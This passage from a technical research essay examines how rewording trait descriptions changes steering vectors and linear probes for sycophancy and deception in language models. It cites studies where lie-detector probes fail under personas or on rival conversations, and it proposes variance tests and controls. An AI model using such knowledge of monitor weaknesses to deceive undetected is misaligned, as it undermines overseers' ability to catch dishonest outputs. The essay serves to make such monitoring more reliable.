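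When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each wording, the AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 of the wordings. A single fixed probe, trained under the remaining wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, but on conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

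The ally conversations could not show whether the readout follows the true value or the expected answer, because the two are always the same with an ally. A probe for either one therefore looks perfect. With a rival the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the expected answer ranks the true values in reverse order.

The same problem could affect trait directions. If warmth and inaccuracy always occur together in the extraction data, a warmth readout passes validation as easily as a sycophancy readout. A's description might produce one readout and B's the other.

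Some of Jayabahu's wordings differed in force as well as phrasing. The mildest only asked the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the model then lied to rivals about 3% of the time. But force does not explain the whole spread in AUC, since two wordings that both led the model to lie about 80% of the time gave new probes with AUCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

In a separate test, Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings to detect whether a deceptive instruction was present, then tested them on a fifth. The AUC ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer. Training on several wordings did not guarantee that a probe would work on a new one.

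These results suggest that a developer with a working direction should be careful about replacing it just because the prompts have changed. Retraining is sometimes better, though. In a version of the game where a Gemma model had to work out the value from a comparison, fixed directions fell to an AUC of 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

Jayabahu also found that a direction trained on conversations with both allies and rivals read out the truth better than one trained on allies alone, but had less effect on behaviour when used for steering. Jayabahu added varying amounts of each direction at layer 32 of a model instructed to lie to rivals. When the secret value was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37% to 52% with the direction trained on both groups, and from 16% to 93% with the one trained on allies alone. Choosing the description whose vector steers better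 could therefore produce a worse monitor.

### Personas and reworded conversations

A description can also change which character the model plays during extraction, as with Jain and colleagues' modes of sycophancy. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests the effect of character more directly by re-extracting trait vectors while the model plays different personas. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different vector under each persona. The more the vectors differed, the more their steering effects and probe performance differed. The researchers warn that monitors built on the default assistant may work less well as the model moves away from that persona.

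*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar failure. A standard truth probe scored only 0.63 and 0.61, close to chance, in two tests where the model played personas that contradict the facts. The probe did much better when the researchers read the activation at the end of the model's turn instead of at the end of the statement, so some of the failure came from where they read the activation, not from the direction alone.

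Some directions depend less on persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers. Researchers trained it on the assistant persona, and it also predicted the choices of quite different personas. Models may represent preferences between tasks more generally than they represent traits like assertiveness.

Rewording the monitored text is a separate problem from rewording the description. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests an honesty direction on paraphrased questions and reports AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59 for all the models. The paper attributes the low scores to the direction's dependence on the phrasing of the training questions. But swapping individual words lowered the scores about as much as restructuring the sentences or translating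 them into another language and back. If phrasing were the main cause, the larger changes should have lowered them more, so the direction may have worked poorly on new questions in general.

Combining several personas may make a monitor less dependent on any one of them. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) extracted a sycophancy direction from Llama 3.2-3B using five sycophantic personas, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five critical ones. Each persona had two versions of its instructions. The direction could detect sycophancy in five datasets that were not used to extract it, although performance varied between them.

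Those datasets fell into two groups. An ordinary probe trained on one dataset worked well on the others in its group and poorly on those in the other group, so the result again depends on the traffic. Mahadik and Skapars improved transfer between the groups by reducing each activation to its position along the three main axes of variation among the personas before training the probe. This sometimes lowered performance when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and adding more personas did not steadily improve the results.

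## Writing and testing a description

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu et al., 2026) defines a sycophantic model as one that emphasises praise and agreement and adapts its views to the user's. The definition doesn't specify how much of each behaviour to include, so the prompt writer decides. A developer who only wants to catch false agreement could instead write: "Agrees with the user's factual claims when they are wrong. Low: agrees when the user is right, and corrects mistakes in an equally friendly tone." High and low responses are then equally friendly and both accept true claims, which should keep most of the friendliness and ordinary agreement out of the vector. This description also mentions only behaviour that a judge can see in a response, not motives such as a wish for approval.

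Another developer would word the same idea differently and get a somewhat different direction. Averaging the directions from several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Averaging over wordings

Researchers should first scale each wording's vector to length 1, so that a wording with a sharper contrast does not count for more. In the model of shared and specific parts, averaging k vectors keeps the shared part whole and cuts the squared length of the specific part to 1/k. The earlier formula for averaging task phrasings, rearranged, then gives the average a cosine with the shared direction of

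√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where ρ is, as before, the cosine between any two wordings' vectors.

| Wordings averaged | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If two developers each average the vectors from their own k wordings, the cosine between their averages is the square of the value in the table. With ρ = 0.5, that cosine is 0.50 when each developer uses one wording and 0.83 when each uses five.

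The formula assumes that the wording-specific parts of the vectors are unrelated, which may not be true if one person writes all the prompts. For example, the writer might always make the sycophantic character enthusiastic. Suppose that 40% of each vector's squared length comes from the trait, 10% from this enthusiasm and 50% from the particular wording. The observed ρ is still 0.5, so the problem can't be detected from the pairwise cosines. But the average of five wordings has a cosine of 0.82 with the trait, instead of the 0.91 given by the formula, and adding more wordings by the same writer can't raise it above 0.89. Using a different writer for each of the five wordings would raise it to 0.88 if the writers' habits are unrelated.

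All the wordings should also describe the same behaviour. Averaging over descriptions of flattery and descriptions of false agreement gives a direction that blends the two, however many descriptions are used.

A more stable direction does not necessarily steer more strongly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' pooled "evil" vector steered no better on average than their best single-form vector, although OLMo's answers were more coherent with the pooled vector (64.4) than with the description vector (56.0).

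An experiment by Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, suggests a reason. They compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 other directions, some random and some built from the same activations. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The table gives the average effect of the other directions, grouped by their cosine similarity to the sycophancy vector.

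| Cosine with the original vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

If the shared direction behaves like the original vector, raising the cosine from 0.71 to 0.91 would add only about six percentage points to the effect. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. The score measures the model's preference between two fixed answers, and free text could be more sensitive to the direction.

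### A test that isolates the description

*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, expressed each concept through several families of prompt templates and learned a new direction from each family. Directions for the same concept were much more similar than directions for different concepts, and the downstream results changed only slightly. A trait pipeline needs the same comparison, with repeated runs added to measure noise.

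A workable test uses eight descriptions of one trait: an original, three paraphrases, two synonyms, a longer definition and a definition with examples. The prompt writer runs four times on each description, for 32 runs in total, and each time writes new instructions, extraction questions and a rubric. The model under study then answers each set of instructions and questions twice, which gives 64 vectors. The model, layer, prompt writer, filtering judge and evaluation questions stay the same. Two neighbouring traits, such as politeness and warmth, provide a comparison.

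Repeating the prompt writer's work matters more than Robertson and colleagues' breakdown of variance might suggest. They ran the standard pipeline for 20 traits in three models, with five instruction pairs and 100 questions, and compared the individual differences between trait-side and opposite-side activations. The instruction pair explained 16% of the variation in direction, the question explained 42%, and the particular combination of the two explained the other 42%.

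The final vector, however, averages over 100 questions but only five instruction pairs. If we treat both as random samples, roughly nine tenths of the error in that average comes from the choice of instruction pairs. Robertson and colleagues found that reweighting the five pairs barely changed the vector (cosine above 0.99), but reweighting cannot show what five new pairs would have given. All five pairs for a trait also came from one description, so the 16% does not include any effect of rewording that description.

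The 64 vectors allow researchers to separate wording, prompt-writer runs and response sampling. They compute the average cosine at each level, with every vector scaled to length 1, and subtract. Here are some invented figures:

| Vectors compared | Average cosine | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different descriptions | 0.60 | 0.60 | Common to all descriptions |
| Same description, different runs | 0.80 | 0.20 | Wording |
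| Same run, different responses | 0.95 | 0.15 | Prompt-writer run |
| A vector with itself | 1.00 | 0.05 | Response sampling |

After the noise correction, the cosine between descriptions is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Researchers can check whether the wording effect is due to chance by shuffling the description labels among the 32 runs many times and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the observed 0.20 (0.80 minus 0.60). They should also calculate the wording effect separately for paraphrases and synonyms, because a synonym may change the trait itself.

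These figures also help in deciding how to use a limited number of runs. Averaging over five descriptions with one run each would give a vector whose cosine with the common part is 0.94. Averaging over five runs of a single description would give only 0.85, because all five share the same wording. Repeated runs are necessary to measure the wording effect, but averaging over new wordings reduces it more.

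For steering, the vectors need comparable strengths. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched them on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move. For a small push of strength c along v, the divergence is approximately

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction in activation space. They chose c for every vector using neutral prompts only, so the behaviour scores could not influence it. Researchers comparing descriptions could do the same and then score all the saved answers under every description's rubric.

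The scoring judge should stay the same too. When Robertson and colleagues had three judge models rate the same 88,000 responses, the average trait scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. The judges' rankings of which settings steered more strongly were largely the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the score. A sample of human ratings is still useful. Luo and colleagues' automatic judge scored 0.56 against three human raters on macro-averaged F1, a measure of classification accuracy, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance.

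A report of the test should include a figure for each use of the direction:

| Outcome | What to report | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Noise-corrected cosine between descriptions | Neighbouring traits |
| Steering | Change in trait score under each rubric, with coherence | No steering and random directions |
| Monitoring | Correlation between readouts, with misses and false alarms at one threshold | The original description |

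For the monitoring row, researchers could choose the threshold that gives the original description's readout a 1% false alarm rate on labelled conversations. They could then apply that threshold to the other readouts, first as a raw value and then as a number of standard deviations above each readout's mean. If errors rise only with the raw value, recalibrating the threshold is enough. The labels should record a visible behaviour, such as accepting a false claim, because labels based on one description's rubric would favour that description.

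### Checks before trusting a direction

A direction can be stable across wordings and still be useless. Two further checks need only the activations from extraction: whether the individual activation differences point the same way, and how much the two sides of the contrast overlap when projected onto the vector. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with more consistent differences, and for those with less overlap.

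Researchers can also compute a separate vector for each of the five instruction pairs and compare them. For "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, Robertson and colleagues found that the vectors from two pairs pointed away from the other three, and dropping those two pairs raised the combined score for trait and coherence by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, a different two pairs stood out, and dropping them lowered the score by 1.3 points. When a pair stands out, it is therefore worth reading its instructions before deciding whether to drop it.

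In September 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil published a stricter protocol and an example of a promising direction that failed it. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged the answers with one of four fixed replies, such as "Are you sure?", and let the models answer again. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. They recorded the residual stream just before the second answer and looked for a "capitulation direction" that would predict the switch.

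Some questions are easier to abandon than others, so a plain difference of means could pick up the topics of those questions. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore compared switches with non-switches on the same question and averaged the differences, using 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama. To test the direction, they computed it without any of the conversations about one question, then used it to score those conversations. Leaving out only one conversation at a time would not have been enough, because the remaining conversations about the same question are nearly identical to it.

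For comparison, they also repeated the calculation 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question. As a positive control, they used the same method to find a direction for whether the conversation contained a challenge at all, which should certainly exist. Before seeing the results, they set the pass mark as an AUC on left-out questions of at least 0.70 that also exceeded the shuffled average by at least two standard deviations.

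| AUC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same data used to compute the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Left-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Shuffled average plus two standard deviations | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither direction passed. Llama's score was within the range that shuffled labels could produce, and Qwen's was barely above it. Qwen's small margin may be overstated, because 0.582 is its best score across 28 layers, while the shuffled average of 0.504 suggests that the best layer was not chosen for the shuffled runs. Without the test on left-out questions, Llama's 0.708 would have looked like a success.

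The result does not rule out a capitulation direction in larger models, in other parts of the network or at another token. The positive control was also much easier than the real task, because a challenge makes the prompt longer and changes its format. It shows that the code works, but not that the method would detect a weak signal. Luo and colleagues recommend testing artificial directions with known cosines to find out how weak a signal the method can detect.

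A developer with a trait direction can use the same protocol but leave out instruction pairs as well as questions. Otherwise the readout may be detecting an instruction that was used to extract the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil treat a good readout as a precondition for steering, but Jayabahu's experiment suggests that this is too strict, since the direction with the worse readout had the larger effect on behaviour. Failing the test is a good reason not to use a direction for monitoring, but the direction may still work for steering.

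Judge output also needs checking for impossible values. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first run, the code searched the verdicts for "CORRECT" and also found it inside "INCORRECT", so a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to answer every trivia question correctly.

Steering experiments need their own controls because adding any vector can change a score. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that diagnose pneumonia, 20 random vectors produced large changes in diagnostic scores at a fixed threshold, and several of the chosen steering vectors did no better than the random ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use random vectors or shuffled labels as controls for their 53 traits.

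Random directions are easy to beat, however. Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector had a larger effect than all 320 random directions they tested. They also built 320 directions by randomly reversing the signs of the pairs' activation differences before averaging them, and four of these had a larger effect than the original vector. This gave a p-value of 0.016, above their cutoff of 0.01.

But reversing signs did not produce unrelated directions. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector, and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.8. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the original direction scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of these cosines is approximately

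A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A was 0.61 for this vector, so many sign-reversed directions were bound to resemble it. Using more pairs does not help, because A does not depend on their number. Researchers who use this control should report the cosines with it.

For sycophancy, Luo and colleagues added a mirrored test in which the user is wrong about a fact in one prompt and right about it in the other. They tried it on two models with two ways of scoring answers. Steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model disagree with the user in general.

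A vector can also score well on multiple-choice tests merely by favouring one answer label. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average standardised effect fell from 4.94 to about zero when the researchers reversed the answer encoding. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the vector with a simple bias added to the answer's logit, and testing the vector on tasks where the model is already at least 95% accurate. If performance on those tasks collapses, the vector is probably just favouring a label.

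### When one description is enough

Repeating the extraction takes little compute compared with searching for the best layer and strength. Robertson and colleagues used about 4,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly to evaluate steered answers. Extraction for 60 combinations of trait and model took about 50 of those hours. At that rate, extracting the 64 vectors in the proposed test would take just over 50 GPU-hours. Evaluating one vector per run at three strengths and a fixed layer, with eight rubrics, would take about 13 more, based on their figures for Gemma 3 27B. A separate search for each of the 32 vectors, with 50 trials each, would take about 120 GPU-hours.

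A smaller pilot is often enough to decide whether to average more wordings. Three wordings with two prompt-writer runs each would take about five GPU-hours and require no steering. If the noise-corrected cosines between wordings are all above 0.9, each wording has a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared direction, and averaging more of them would change little. The 0.9 cutoff is a judgement, and six vectors give only a rough estimate, so a borderline result calls for more runs.

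A developer who wants to amplify a trait in one model can skip the pilot and use a single description if the vector passes a behavioural test that does not depend on the description's own rubric. Steering may add little if the model already shows the trait strongly. Zeng and colleagues used the model's unsteered score alone to predict whether steering would add much, treating a score of 70 or more as a sign that it would not. These predictions agreed with their full results for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, where a full search took 3 to 13 GPU-hours per trait.

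Using a single description is riskier for a monitor with a fixed threshold than for steering, because rewording the description can change which conversations the monitor flags even when steering is unaffected. It is also riskier for a published claim about how a model represents sycophancy, such as the cosine between the sycophancy direction and another trait's direction. If the claim is based on one wording, a reader cannot tell whether another wording would have reversed it.
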